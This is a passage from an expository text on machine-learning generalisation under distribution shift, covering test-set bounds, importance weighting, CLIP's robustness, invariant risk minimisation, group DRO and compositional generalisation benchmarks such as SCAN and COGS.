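Machine learning turns on "one simple trick", according to Hardt (2025), in *The Emerging Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks*, namely splitting the data into a training set and a test set. The trick rests on results such as an inequality that Wassily Hoeffding proved in 1963. Suppose a team has a finished model and m test cases that come independently from P and played no part in building it. Each answer is right or wrong, like the toss of a coin with an unknown bias. Hoeffding's inequality limits the chance that the test error lands far from the true error:

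Pr(|test error − error on P| ≥ ε) ≤ 2 × e^(−2mε²)

To pin accuracy down to within one percentage point with 95% confidence, the team sets ε to 0.01 and requires the right-hand side to be at most 0.05. Solving for m gives

m ≥ ln(2 / 0.05) / (2 × 0.01²) = 3.689 / 0.0002 ≈ 18,445

So 18,445 test cases are enough for a margin of one percentage point. The earlier figure of 10,000 images for about the same margin used a normal approximation, whereas Hoeffding's inequality holds for any number of cases. Halving the margin takes four times as many cases, and a test set of 1,000 gives a margin of 4.3 points.

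The formula does not depend on the size of the model, the training method or the difficulty of the task. *Tutorial on Practical Prediction Theory for Classification* (Langford, 2005) calls independent draws from the distribution the "only unverifiable assumption". It also gives a tighter bound for a model that makes no mistakes on m test examples. With 95% confidence, the model's true error is at most ln(1/0.05)/m, which is below 0.1% when m is 3,000.

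The guarantee covers one model, which the team must choose before looking at the test results. For the one-point margin to hold for 100 finished models at once, the team needs about 41,500 cases, because the required number of cases grows only with the logarithm of the number of models. Repeated tuning against the same test set voids the formal guarantee, but the effect seems to be typically small, as Recht and colleagues found on ImageNet. Roelofs, Shankar and colleagues (2019) studied more than a hundred contests on Kaggle, a website for machine-learning competitions. Contestants checked their progress against one test set many times, and a fresh one decided the final ranking. Comparing results on the two sets, they found little evidence of substantial overfitting.

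### What remains when the distribution changes

If the cases in use come from another distribution, Q, the 18,445 test cases still pin down the error on P. They put no limit on the error on Q unless the team knows how far apart P and Q are. The simplest limit is

error on Q ≤ error on P + TV(P, Q)

TV, the total variation distance, is the largest difference between the probabilities that P and Q assign to the same set of photographs with their answers. If a tenth of the photographs in use come from the beach and the rest are as before, the distance is 0.1, and an error of 6% could rise to as much as 16%. If they all come from the beach, the distance is 1, and the limit is useless because it is above 100%.

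Ben-David, Crammer and colleagues (2010), in *A theory of learning from different domains*, obtained a finer limit by counting only differences that matter to the kind of model in use:

error on Q ≤ error on P + d(P, Q) + λ

The term d is the largest difference, over all pairs of models of that kind, between how often the two models disagree on P and how often they disagree on Q. λ is the lowest total error, on P plus Q, that any single model of that kind can reach. The proof, which *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) also sketches, uses the model that reaches λ as a reference. On Q, the error rate of the team's model is at most the reference model's error rate plus the rate at which the two disagree. That disagreement rate is at most d higher on Q than on P, and on P it is at most the sum of the two models' error rates. Adding these terms gives the limit.

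A team can measure its error on P and estimate d from unlabelled photographs, but it needs labelled cases from Q to measure λ. *From Approximation to Emergence* also includes an impossibility result for inputs outside the training support. For example, two towns could have identical training photographs, but the grey animals on the beach are wolves in one town and identical-looking dogs in the other. No method that learns only from the training photographs can do well in both towns. *A survey on domain adaptation theory* (2020) describes constructed cases in which the labelling rule is fixed and the measured distance is small, yet a learner without labels from the target is still likely to be wrong more than half the time.

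These results show that a team needs either labelled data from Q or an assumption about Q, but they do not show that models usually fail under shift. Advocates of broader data would rather collect the labelled data than rely on an assumption.

### How teams broaden their data

The most direct method is to collect cases where the model will be used, as Koh and colleagues did when they added a slide from the fifth hospital to the training data. But broader data can lower accuracy in some conditions. In *Robustness Is a Function, Not a Number* (2026), a study of models that drive from camera images, adding a second training domain raised accuracy on one set of unseen urban scenes from 60.6% to 70.1% but lowered it on the original domain from 100% to 98.3%. Adding a third domain lowered accuracy on one other test condition from 99.4% to 94.1%. The study also found that deliberately training on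 difficult conditions could partly substitute for more data.

Sometimes a team already has the right kinds of case in the wrong proportions. *Importance weighting* corrects the proportions without new data, by giving each training case the weight

w(x) = q(x) / p(x)

where p(x) and q(x) are the probabilities of input x in training and in use. Kimura and Hino (2024), in *A Short Survey on Importance Weighting for Machine Learning*, show why this works under covariate shift. Let loss(x) be the average loss on input x, which is the same in training and in use because the labelling rule has not changed. The average weighted loss in training is then

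Σ p(x) × [q(x) / p(x)] × loss(x) = Σ q(x) × loss(x)

The p(x) cancels and leaves the average loss in use.

Suppose wolves in snow make up 2% of the training photographs and 20% of those seen in use. Each such photograph gets a weight of 10, and every other photograph a weight of 0.80/0.98, or about 0.82. Weighting reduces precision, because 2% of the photographs now carry a fifth of the total weight. As a result, 10,000 weighted photographs give about the same precision as roughly 3,800 unweighted ones. Kimura and Hino report that full weighting is unstable in small samples and describe milder versions, one of which raises each weight to a power between 0 and 1. A power of one half would reduce the weight of 10 to about 3.2. *Handling covariate shift by model averaging* (2026) describes the choice of power as a trade-off between correcting the shift and limiting the variance.

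Where the training data has no support, reweighting cannot help and the team needs new data. If it has no beach photographs, p(x) is zero on the beach, and the weighted average covers only the old places. Fang, Lu and colleagues (2023), in *Generalizing Importance Weighting to A Universal Solver for Distribution Shift Problems*, prove that the weighted average then always understates the true risk, because it omits the loss on the missing cases. In their example, red and blue points lie in four squares, but the training data comes only from the two left squares, red above and blue below. Weighting works if the right-hand squares repeat this pattern. If the colours there are reversed, a model that extends the pattern gets the whole right side wrong and scores 50%, the same as guessing. Their remedy takes a few labelled cases from the place of use, picks out those that resemble nothing in the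 training data, and adds them directly to the training loss. Four labelled points, one per square, were enough in the reversed example.

*Augmentation* alters examples in ways that leave the right answer unchanged. The animal team could crop or darken its photographs. NVIDIA's *NeMo Data Designer* (2026) applies the idea to instructions for language models. The accuracy of early versions of the company's Nemotron models rose or fell by as much as 15 points when the same questions came with reworded instructions. NVIDIA then generated a pool of interchangeable wordings and trained Nemotron 3 Nano on a mixture of 25% standard and 75% varied instructions. Sensitivity to wording fell by about half on tests of science, general knowledge, mathematics and coding. Augmentation takes little work, but it covers only the variations that someone has thought of.

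A team can also simulate cases and randomise the conditions. For example, it could render animals under random light, weather and camera angles, over ranges wide enough to include the real conditions. The model can still fail on anything the simulator gets wrong in every scene, such as the look of wet fur. Some models for tabular data learned from millions of synthetic tables, according to *Understanding the Surprising Generalization Properties of Tabular Foundation Models* (Shaheen, Ma and colleagues, 2026).

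Large-scale pretraining covers a broad range of cases without anyone having to choose them. Images collected from across the web will include many beaches, for example. But it is then hard to tell whether a model trained on them generalises or had the test cases in its training data.

### The source of CLIP's robustness

The best-known evidence for broad data is CLIP, which OpenAI trained on 400 million images with text from the web. Its accuracy was only about 6 points lower on ImageNetV2 than on ImageNet, half the drop of most models trained on ImageNet. CLIP differed from those models in several ways at once. Its training set was larger and came from a different distribution, it learned from captions instead of class labels, and it classified images by comparing them with text prompts. It also used a *contrastive loss*, which trains a model to match each image to its own caption and not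 to the others.

Fang, Ilharco and colleagues (2022), in *Data Determines Distributional Robustness in Contrastive Language Image Pre-training (CLIP)*, tested these explanations using effective robustness, which is how far a model's accuracy under distribution shift exceeds what its ID accuracy predicts. Earlier work had already ruled out dataset size, because training on a random subset of a dataset lowers accuracy but leaves effective robustness unchanged.

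"Data Determines Distributional Robustness in Contrastive Language Image Pre-training (CLIP)" tested the role of language by training one model on the original titles, descriptions and tags of 463,622 ImageNet photographs and another on the class labels of the same photographs. The two models had about the same effective robustness, far below that of OpenAI's CLIP. Starting the caption-trained model from CLIP's trained text encoder raised its accuracy but not its effective robustness.

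They also ran the reverse test on almost 15 million captioned photographs from the YFCC collection, which do make CLIP-style models more robust. They trained a new model on the images alone, then trained it to classify 1.7 million of them, using labels found by a simple search for class names in the captions. It scored 35.7% on ImageNet and averaged 18.8% on the shifted test sets, compared with 37.9% and 19.9% for a CLIP model trained with the full captions. Contrastive losses gave little or no effective robustness when the training images came from ImageNet, and varying the prompts in over a hundred ways did not explain CLIP's advantage either.

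The remaining explanation is the training distribution, whose effect Fang and colleagues attribute to greater diversity. The evidence that the distribution matters is stronger than the evidence that diversity is the reason, because YFCC and ImageNet differ in many other ways. *Distributionally Robust Classification on a Data Budget* (2023) points out that the experiments used low-accuracy models, and it still treats the cause of CLIP's robustness as an open question. For a team with a budget, the most important result may be that another million photographs from the same distribution would improve accuracy without making the model any more robust than its accuracy predicts.

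*From Shortcut to Induction Head* (2025) varied the diversity of training data more directly, in a small artificial task. A model had to find an earlier occurrence of a trigger symbol and copy the symbol that followed it. When the trigger's position varied little in training, the model could succeed by copying from a fixed position. As the range of positions widened, accuracy on out-of-distribution sequences tended to rise, which suggests that the model had learned to search for the trigger. Broader training data may therefore help even with cases it does not cover, because a shortcut that works on narrow data is less accurate on broad data.

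### Does the training data have to match?

In their August 2026 study, Shaheen and colleagues trained 88 *tabular foundation models* from scratch, each on a single real table, and tested every model on 107 other datasets. Such a model receives some labelled rows of a new table and predicts the labels of other rows without further training.

Training on a table from the same domain as the test worked no better than training on a table from another domain. For example, a model trained on a medical table did not do best on medical tests. A table that worked well for one test tended to work well for most. A table of 7,063 colleges produced one of the best models, with an average AUC of 0.918 on 72 classification datasets, close to a random forest (a standard method that combines many decision trees). The number of columns in the training table predicted success far better than the number of rows.

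Shaheen and colleagues explain this by the number of tasks. Training uses one column at a time as the answer and others as the inputs, so a table with more columns offers far more tasks. When they kept the table fixed and raised the number of tasks from five to tens of thousands, AUC rose from barely above guessing to a good level. Using a broader set of tables also helped. When they removed every table with fewer than 30 columns from a collection of 1,732, the share of variance explained on the regression tests fell from 0.815 to 0.789, even though such tables are usually poor training material on their own.

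The study therefore supports using broad pretraining data and weakens the case for matching by subject. (About a quarter of the training tables were categorised as "other", so the study could have missed a small effect of subject.) It does not weaken the case for matching by place of use, because the model always received labelled rows from the table on which it was tested, in effect a sample of the target distribution. The models that predicted best were also the best at finding the label of a row they had already been given, with a correlation of 0.89, which suggests that they work largely by looking up similar rows. A project can therefore take pretraining data from almost anywhere if it contains enough varied tasks, but the labelled examples given to the model should still come from the place of use.

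### Rare cases and what they cost

The main objection to this approach is that the world has too many cases to cover. If photographs differ in ten attributes with four possible values each, there are about a million combinations, and with fifteen attributes there are over a billion. Each photograph collected adds to the cost. Testing has the same problem, since a case that occurs once in 100,000 photographs has only a 17% chance of appearing among 18,445 random test cases.

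Defenders reply that coverage need only follow the frequency and cost of cases in use. With z running over the combinations, the expected cost of errors per case is

Σ q(z) × cost(z) × error rate(z)

A million missing combinations that together make up 0.1% of use can add at most 0.1 percentage points to the error rate. A team can estimate the share of new photographs that will show an unseen combination by dividing the number of combinations seen exactly once by the number of photographs (the Good–Turing estimate). If 300 combinations appear only once among 10,000 photographs, about 3% of the next batch will show an unseen combination.

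Priorities should also depend on how serious the errors are. A case that occurs once in 100,000 photographs, but whose errors are 10,000 times as serious as usual, deserves as much attention as an ordinary case that makes up a tenth of use. The team should seek out such cases, test them separately, and use importance weights to restore the true proportions when it needs an overall average. By Langford's result, about 300 independent examples without a mistake would put the error rate on such a case below 1%.

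This reply works when the team can list its most serious mistakes in advance and the share of unseen combinations shrinks as the data grows. For some inputs that share stays high. Most long sentences are new combinations of familiar words. Each one is rare, but together they make up much of a language model's input, so no one can collect them all beforehand. A team also cannot collect data from a hospital that has not yet bought its system.

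## The case for learning what stays the same across domains

Even if a team trains its tumour detector on slides from thirty hospitals, the next customer might use a stain or scanner that none of those hospitals used. Arjovsky observes in his thesis that most practical problems come with plenty of data, but often not the right kind. A self-driving car, for example, trains in certain cities but has to drive in many others.

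A second school of thought therefore looks for relations that hold in every domain. If the link between stain colour and cancer differs among the training hospitals, it will probably differ again at the next one. If the link between cell shape and cancer is the same at all of them, it has a better chance of holding at a hospital nobody has visited. Arjovsky, Bottou and colleagues (2019), in *Invariant Risk Minimization*, compare this to physics. Apples and planets obey the same equations, and agreement between such different settings is a reason to trust the equations elsewhere. Their target is the risk in the worst environment (their word for a domain):

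OOD risk of f = max R_e(f), over all environments e

The maximum includes environments that nobody has seen, so no test set can measure it.

### Why plain training takes shortcuts

*Shortcut learning* means relying on a feature that predicts the answer in the training data but has nothing to do with the task. A network that recognises horses by a copyright tag in the corner of the photo has learned a shortcut. Plain training only minimises average error, and Mucsányi and colleagues point out that it doesn't stop a model from using spurious features alone. Shortcuts also tend to be simpler than the relevant features, and networks tend to fit simple features first. Once a shortcut handles most training examples, a large network can memorise the exceptions, which leaves no training error to push it towards the relevant features.

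Delzer and Bender (2026), in *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans*, produced this effect with tissue patches from two Camelyon17 hospitals. In their data, 98% of the healthy patches came from one hospital and 98% of the tumour patches from the other, so only 16 of the 800 training patches broke the pattern. The network classified every training patch correctly, including those 16, and scored 99% on validation patches with the same pattern. On a test set that balanced the four combinations of hospital and diagnosis, it scored 55.3% overall and 9.2% on the worst of the four.

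A random split hides the problem because the training and test data contain the same shortcut. Arjovsky and colleagues give the example of MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits. The digits came from different writers under different conditions, and the makers of MNIST shuffled them so that the training and test data had similar mixes of writers. The shuffling discarded the information about which features vary from writer to writer. A team that wants to find stable relations has to keep its domains separate and record where each example came from.

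### Coloured MNIST

Arjovsky and colleagues built a small task in which the shortcut is easy to see. The model has to classify a handwritten digit as low (0 to 4) or high (5 to 9), but a random 25% of the labels are wrong. Each digit is coloured red or green. Red usually goes with "high" and green with "low", and how often this holds varies by environment.

| Rule | First training environment | Second training environment | Test |
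|---|---|---|---|
| Follow the shape | 75% right | 75% right | 75% right |
| Follow the colour | 80% right | 90% right | 10% right |

With equal amounts of data from the two training environments, colour is right 85% of the time. Combining colour with shape does not lower the error, because colour is more likely to be right even when the two disagree. The odds that colour is right are 85 to 15, or 5.7 to 1, and the odds for shape are 3 to 1, so colour is right in 5.7 out of 8.7 disagreements, or 65%. A model that always follows colour therefore achieves the lowest possible training error, 15%, but it is wrong on 90% of the test images. More data from the same two environments would not help. *Does Invariant Risk Minimization Capture Invariance?* (2021) reduces the task to two bits, one for shape and one for colour, and finds the same 90% test error.

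The example needs the wrong labels. Without them, shape would predict the label every time, so plain training could minimise its error by learning shape.

After plain training, real networks performed roughly as calculated, averaging 87.4% in the training environments (slightly above 85%, probably because they memorised some images) and 17.1% at test. Yet the training data does contain a clue that shape is the more stable feature. A model that predicts from colour with 85% confidence is underconfident in one training environment and overconfident in the other, whereas 75% is the right confidence for predictions from shape in both.

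### Four methods and what they need

| Method | What it looks for | What it needs | Shift it addresses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invariant causal prediction | variables with the same relation to the answer everywhere | meaningful variables, domain labels | changes to anything except how the answer arises |
| Invariant risk minimisation (IRM) | learned features with the same best classifier everywhere | domain labels, many varied domains | correlation shift |
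| Feature matching | learned features with the same distribution everywhere | domain labels; for a known target, its unlabelled data | changes in appearance, with stable answer frequencies |
| Group distributionally robust optimisation (group DRO) | the lowest loss on the worst group | a group label for every example | subpopulation shift |

**Invariant causal prediction.** Peters, Bühlmann and Meinshausen (2015), in *Causal inference using invariant prediction*, start from a property of causes. Given all the direct causes of Y, the distribution of Y stays the same when other things change, provided that nothing interferes with Y itself. Their method searches for this stability. For every set S of variables, it tests whether

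Y = γ × X_S + noise

holds with the same coefficients γ and the same distribution of noise in every domain. It then returns the variables that appear in every set that passes.

Suppose Y is the level of a river, rainfall raises the level, and a gauge measures it with a small error. Two regions differ only in how variable their rainfall is. Rainfall alone passes the test, and so does rainfall with the gauge. The gauge alone and the empty set both fail. The method returns rainfall because it is in both sets that passed. If the regions had been identical, every set would have passed, including the empty one, and the method would have returned nothing. Peters and colleagues can therefore limit the chance of naming a false cause, but they will sometimes miss true ones. They applied the method to experiments that switched off genes, where the variables were the activities of other genes.

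Photographs do not come with such variables, since no single pixel causes the label "cow". The number of sets also doubles with each added variable, so twenty variables give over a million sets.

**Invariant risk minimisation.** IRM learns the variables from the data. Let Φ be the learned features and w a classifier that uses them:

minimise Σ R_e(w∘Φ), with w the best classifier for Φ in every training environment

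This condition is also weaker than the one Peters and colleagues use, because the amount of noise may vary. Suppose the variance of the rainfall and the variance of the noise in the river level are both 10 in one region and 20 in the other, and the gauge's error has a variance of 1. Invariant causal prediction now rejects every set. Rainfall still meets IRM's condition, since its coefficient is 1 in both regions. Plain training on the pooled data gives

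predicted level = 0.06 × rainfall + 0.94 × gauge reading

The rule that uses the gauge has an average squared error of 0.94, compared with 15 for a rule based on rainfall alone. But if the gauge sticks at 100 in a new region, the first rule's error jumps to about 8,800, while the rainfall rule's error stays near 15.

The exact problem is hard to solve, so Arjovsky and colleagues replace the condition with a penalty, whose weight is c:

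minimise Σ [R_e(f) + c × (slope_e)²]

The slope measures how fast the loss in environment e changes when all the model's outputs are scaled up or down. It is zero when the model's confidence is right for that environment. In Coloured MNIST with the usual logarithmic loss, a colour rule with 85% confidence has slopes of +0.087 and −0.087 in the two environments, and a shape rule with 75% confidence has a slope of zero in both. The shape rule has the lower penalised loss once c exceeds about 19.

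In the original experiment, IRM scored 70.8% in training and 66.9% at test. A network given only greyscale images scored 73.5% and 73.0%, so IRM achieved most of the possible test accuracy even though nobody had specified that it should ignore colour. Arjovsky and colleagues also warned that a model can pass the slope test without being invariant.

IRM has much less to offer under pure covariate shift. If P(Y|X) is the same everywhere, the full input already meets the invariance condition, so no features need to be removed. *Empirical or Invariant Risk Minimization?* (2020) includes a version of Coloured MNIST like this, in which colour and label are linked only through the selection of images. Arjovsky and colleagues suggest that many ordinary labelling tasks are similar, because people label a picture by looking at it, and that this helps to explain why plain training works well. A biopsy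 result, by contrast, does not come from the X-ray that a model uses to predict it.

**Feature matching.** Matching methods add a different penalty:

minimise source error + c × distance between the feature distributions of the domains

Methods that match features across domains are usually justified by applying the bound of Ben-David and colleagues to the learned features. Under this bound, the error in the new domain is at most the source error plus the distance between the domains plus λ, the lowest total error that any single classifier can reach on both. Training reduces the first two terms and often treats λ as a constant. But λ also depends on the features, and in Coloured MNIST it can be large enough to make the bound useless. Half the images are red in every environment, so the features of a model that uses only colour have the same distribution in each. The model's source error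 is 15% and the distance is zero, yet its test error is 90%. The best single classifier for colour would be wrong on 85% of the training images and 10% of the test images, which makes λ 95%. The bound is useful only when λ is small, which rules out features whose relation to the answer changes between domains.

Matching can also do harm when class frequencies differ between domains. In an example from Arjovsky and colleagues, half the source cases and 90% of the target cases belong to class 1. With matched features, the classifier must predict class 1 equally often in both domains. If it predicts class 1 half the time, it gets at least 40% of the target cases wrong. The paper gives 20% as the highest possible accuracy, but these figures allow up to 60%. Training on the source without matching could have worked well.

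**Group DRO.** This method replaces the average loss with the loss on the worst group:

minimise max R_g(f), over the groups g in the training data

During training, each group's weight rises when its loss is high. *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts* (2019) applied the method to large networks, which can memorise small groups, bringing every group's training loss close to zero. The paper countered this with strong regularisation, which limits how closely the network can fit its training data, for example by penalising large weights or stopping training early. It also added C/√n to the loss of each group, where n is the number of examples in the group and C is a constant, so the addition for a group of 8 was seven times that for a group of 392. With these changes, worst-group accuracy improved markedly over plain training on several benchmarks, including Waterbirds,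 which consists of images of birds pasted onto land or water backgrounds.

Which rule group DRO picks depends on how the team defines the groups. If the groups in Coloured MNIST are the two training environments, the colour rule's worst error is 20% and the shape rule's is 25%, so group DRO picks colour. If the groups are the four combinations of label and colour, the colour rule has 100% error in two of them, while the shape rule has 25% error in all four. Group DRO then picks shape, but only because the team already knew that colour was the problem.

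### How corrections perform when exceptions are scarce

The founding experiments had clear domains or large groups. Later benchmarks, including DomainBed, gave mixed results, and in some, plain training matched or beat the specialised methods. Delzer and Bender tested five corrections under even harder conditions, using nine versions of five image datasets, most with only 8 training images and 2 validation images in each minority group. Every correction started from the same network, which had already learned the shortcut.

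Besides group DRO, they tested DFR, which retrains only the last layer on equal numbers of examples from each group. P-ClArC and RR-ClArC make the network less sensitive to the direction in its internal features that represents the shortcut. CFKD alters images until the network changes its answer. A teacher then picks out the altered images whose true class is still the same, and CFKD adds these to the training data. The table gives worst-group accuracy in per cent for five of the nine versions. Methods that need group labels used the true ones.

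| Dataset and shortcut | Uncorrected | DFR | Group DRO | RR-ClArC | CFKD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Squares, background brightness | 1.8 | 4.8 | 50.3 | 53.6 | 88.3 |
| Smiling faces, watermark | 7.3 | 34.1 | 4.8 | 32.6 | 51.2 |
| Camelyon17, hospital, two minority groups | 9.2 | 23.0 | 53.9 | 68.7 | 45.9 |
| Camelyon17, hospital, one minority group | 42.1 | 60.5 | 75.6 | 54.9 | 36.2 |
| Ovarian follicles, size | 48.1 | 70.8 | 66.7 | 66.7 | 66.7 |

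Group DRO raised the average accuracy across groups on all nine versions, by 0.3 to 17 points. CFKD had the highest average on six. That ranking deserves some caution, because Bender is also one of CFKD's inventors, and the teacher in these experiments was a model trained on balanced data, which the other methods did not have. Group DRO normally trains a network from the start, so applying it after training probably made it less effective. The study did not test IRM, and its Camelyon17 test used the same two hospitals as training, so it measured resistance to a shortcut rather than accuracy at a new hospital.

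The practical difficulties seem more certain than the ranking. Few datasets come with group labels, so Delzer and Bender also tried SpRAy, a tool that clusters images by which parts influenced the network's answer. With SpRAy's labels, group DRO's worst-group accuracy on the Camelyon17 version with one minority group fell from 75.6% to 38.6%, below the uncorrected network's accuracy. Choosing between versions of a model was also unreliable. When a minority group has only two validation images, a model that is right half the time on that group has a one-in-four chance of getting both right, so a long search will turn up some models that look perfect by luck.

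*Stylized Meta-Album* (Mussard, Gauffre and colleagues, 2025) combined image classes with artistic styles to create thousands of groups. Simple balancing and methods that use group labels remained competitive, but the ranking of methods changed as the number of groups grew.

### Three hospitals are too few

A relation that holds at three hospitals may hold everywhere, or the three may happen to agree. Rosenfeld, Ravikumar and Risteski (2020), in *The Risks of Invariant Risk Minimization*, worked out how many domains IRM needs. In their model, each example has some features with a fixed relation to the answer and d others whose relation varies by domain. They assume unlimited data from each of E domains. When the input is a linear mixture of these features, IRM finds the right predictor if E is greater than d. If E is d or less, its solution relies on the varying features, and a predictor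 that uses only those features can have a lower training loss than the right one.

By this rule, three training hospitals are enough for at most two varying features, but hospitals differ in far more than two ways. Coloured MNIST is a favourable case because it has two environments and one varying feature. For non-linear mixtures, Rosenfeld and colleagues show that a predictor can nearly satisfy IRM's objective and almost match the right predictor on the training domains, yet behave like one from plain training in a domain that is different enough. If the correlations reverse in that domain, its accuracy is close to zero.

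Arjovsky and colleagues acknowledged that their guarantee required many environments, though two were often enough in their experiments. A team can create more environments by splitting its data by scanner or date, but random subsets add no information, and a badly chosen split can introduce new spurious correlations. In the WILDS comparison on Camelyon17, which has three training hospitals, feature matching (CORAL), IRM and group DRO all did worse than plain training at the fifth hospital, though the gaps for IRM and group DRO were within the usual variation between runs.

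This objection seems decisive for a project with only a few domains and no other knowledge of what varies. It is weaker when there are hundreds of domains, or when the team understands the mechanism well enough to say which features are stable. Only tests on real data can settle the separate question of whether features chosen because they are thought to be causes carry over better to new domains.

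### The cost of ignoring useful features

Invariance also reduces accuracy when nothing goes wrong. As long as the gauge works, ignoring it makes the average squared error sixteen times as large. Rosenfeld and colleagues make the general point that the ideal invariant predictor excludes, by design, informative features whose relation to the answer varies across domains.

Whether this is worthwhile depends on how likely the relation is to break and who bears the cost. In Coloured MNIST, the colour rule is right 85% of the time if colour behaves as in training and 10% of the time if it reverses. With probability p of a reversal, its expected accuracy is

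85 − 75p

The shape rule always scores 75%, so it does better on average only if p is above about 13%. The team cannot estimate this probability from the training environments, because colour and label agree most of the time in both. It has to use what it knows about how the colours arise.

An average over hospitals may also be the wrong measure, because patients at a hospital where the link reverses get a model that is wrong nine times out of ten and gain nothing from good results elsewhere. In a medical system, it can be reasonable to give up ten points of accuracy at every other hospital to avoid that failure, but a similar trade-off probably isn't reasonable for a film recommender.

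## The case for targeting new combinations of known parts

A user might ask a language model to translate a contract, pull out the deadlines and sort them by date. The training data may include many examples of each step but none of this sequence. Advocates of compositional generalisation think most useful tasks are like this. They argue that a project should aim for a model that learns reusable parts and ways of combining them, and should test it on combinations absent from training.

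Simple arithmetic supports targeting new combinations of known parts. With 20 basic operations and chains of five, there are 20⁵, or 3.2 million, different tasks. A team that collected one example of each at a rate of 1,000 a day would need almost nine years. A learner that can recombine operations needs to learn only the 20 operations and the rule for chaining them. Adding one operation creates another 884,101 chains for the team to collect, but this learner only has to learn the new operation.

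Language is similar. Lake and Baroni (2017) point out in *Generalization without Systematicity* that the vast majority of sentences occur only once, even in a large collection of text.

### From the phrase book to SCAN

The classic version of the argument is about human minds. In *Connectionism and Cognitive Architecture* (1988), Fodor and Pylyshyn imagined someone who learns English from an enormous phrase book. This person could know how to say that Granny's cat is on Uncle Arthur's mat, but not that Uncle Arthur's cat is on Granny's mat. Real speakers don't have such gaps. Anyone who understands "John loves the girl" also understands "the girl loves John". This property is called systematicity, and it does not depend on the more disputable claim that people could in principle understand infinitely many sentences.

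Fodor and Pylyshyn explain this by structure. The two sentences have the same parts and grammatical pattern, and each word contributes about the same meaning to both. Thoughts are systematic too, so they must also have parts. The neural networks of the time learned from how often things occurred together, which did not ensure that a network able to handle one sentence could handle the other. Fodor and Pylyshyn concluded that the mind is not such a network, although a network might be the machinery on which a system of structured symbols runs.

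Their argument leaves open whether a network could learn to be systematic from examples. Lake and Baroni tested this with SCAN, a set of 20,910 commands that a network must translate into actions. For example, "jump twice" becomes JUMP JUMP. They trained 180 versions of recurrent networks, which read a command one word at a time, and held different commands out of training in each experiment.

| What training left out | Best accuracy on it |
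|---|---|
| a random fifth of the commands | 99.8% |
| all commands that need more than 22 actions | 20.8% |
| all longer commands that contain "turn left" | 90.3% |
| all longer commands that contain "jump" | 1.2% |

In the "jump" test, the networks saw "jump" by itself many times, and saw "walk", "run" and "look" in every kind of longer command. The same test with "turn left" was much easier because the networks had seen its action combined with others in the answers to commands such as "walk left", whereas JUMP appeared only in the answer to "jump".

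Lake and Baroni took the results as evidence that the networks had not learned rules. The random split showed that the networks could learn the task, and the training data for the harder tests illustrated every modifier and connective they needed. One such rule is

translate(x twice) = translate(x) translate(x)

A learner that knows the rule for "twice" needs only the meaning of "jump" to carry out "jump twice". According to Lake and Baroni, the training and test distributions are quite similar when both are described in terms of rules. On this view, a new combination is out-of-distribution as a string of words but nearly in-distribution as an application of known rules.

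The networks did more than memorise, though. When Lake and Baroni added eight longer "jump" commands to the training data, accuracy on the remaining ones rose to 38.3%, and with 32 it reached 88.4%. A network that succeeded with "turn left" could still make odd mistakes, such as correctly translating "jump right and turn left twice" but not "jump right and turn left".

Researchers disagreed about how much SCAN measures. *Jump to better conclusions* (2018) argues that it does not necessarily test for strong generalisation.

 

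### COGS and the limits of old results

*COGS* (Kim and Linzen, 2020) moved the test closer to English. A network has to turn a sentence into a logical formula that records who did what. The word "hedgehog" appears in only one training sentence, as the subject ("A hedgehog ate the cake"), and the test uses it as an object ("The baby liked the hedgehog"). Other tests require new sentence structures. For example, phrases like "the cake on the plate" occur only as objects in training but as subjects in the test. Training sentences also nest clauses or phrases at most two deep, while test sentences nest them three to twelve deep.

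Kim and Linzen tested two recurrent networks and a Transformer, the design behind today's language models, on 21 kinds of held-out case. All three scored 96% to 99% on ordinary test sentences, but only 16% to 35% on the held-out cases. On new sentence structures they scored zero or close to it. A Transformer with five times as many parameters did no better. Training on 100 examples of each new word instead of one helped, but only with familiar structures.

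The scores may understate what the networks had learned, because an answer counted as correct only if it matched the expected formula exactly. *ReCOGS* (2023) identifies three incidental details of the formulas that strongly affect performance, so it questions whether COGS measures the ability to work out meanings. Notation does not seem to explain all the errors, though, because in 90.3% of those on deeper nesting, the network ended its answer too early.

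These results come from old models. The COGS networks had about 10 million parameters and were trained on the COGS training set without pretraining. Their failures, like the CFQ results, show that a high ID score does not guarantee success on new combinations, but they do not show how current models perform.

### Building composition in, or training for it

One response is to build the structure into the network. Lake and Baroni suggested giving a network a separate function for each modifier, connective and action, so that it would only have to learn how to apply them. Kim and Linzen suggested networks whose computations follow the tree structure of a sentence. They also pointed to permutation-equivariant networks, in which swapping two words of the same kind in the input swaps the matching parts of the output, so whatever the network learns about "walk" also applies to "jump". They report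 that one such network solved all the SCAN tests that introduce a new basic command.

*Compositional Generalization Requires Compositional Parsers* (2022) also favours built-in structure. It describes the word-level tests in COGS as filling fixed templates, which is easier than interpreting a new structure. But designers must know the relevant parts and rules before they can build them in. They know them for SCAN, which was generated from a grammar, but nobody has a complete grammar of contracts or photographs.

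Another response is to keep the network's architecture and change its training. Lake and Baroni (2023), in *Human-like systematic generalization through a meta-learning neural network*, trained a small standard Transformer on 100,000 short tasks, each with its own randomly generated grammar. In one task, "dax" might mean a red circle and "fep" might mean "repeat three times", so "dax fep" would mean three red circles. In the next task, the words had other meanings. The network received some worked examples and had to interpret new instructions. Memorising the meaning of "dax" was useless, so training rewarded inferring meanings from the examples and combining them.

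The researchers then gave 25 people and the network the same test, based on a grammar that was not used in training. People's answers followed the rules 80.7% of the time. The network from the best of ten training runs got every answer right when it gave its most probable response.

For SCAN and COGS, Lake and Baroni varied the meanings of existing words from task to task during training. Error on the "jump" test fell from 99.27% with ordinary training to 0.22% with the same network design. On the word-level COGS tests, it fell from 6.08% to 0.87%. These results are good evidence against the claim that ordinary networks cannot learn to compose. *The dynamic interplay between in-context and in-weight learning* reports that the ability to compose can also emerge in large language models trained on text.

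The network still got every answer wrong on SCAN's longer action sequences and on the new sentence structures in COGS. Lake and Baroni conclude that their method works when a new task is in-distribution relative to the training tasks, even if its test questions are out-of-distribution relative to its worked examples. A team using this method therefore has to decide which kinds of recombination the network should practise.

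### Dividing the task outside the network

A team can also leave much of the combining to ordinary software. *Language model harnesses can be Compositional Generalizers* (Zhang, Chakraborty and Khattab, November 2026) studies this approach. A *harness* is the program around a language model that controls what the model receives and carries out the model's actions. Many harnesses add each action and its result to one growing prompt. On a long task, that prompt can become unlike anything in the model's training data, even if each step is easy.

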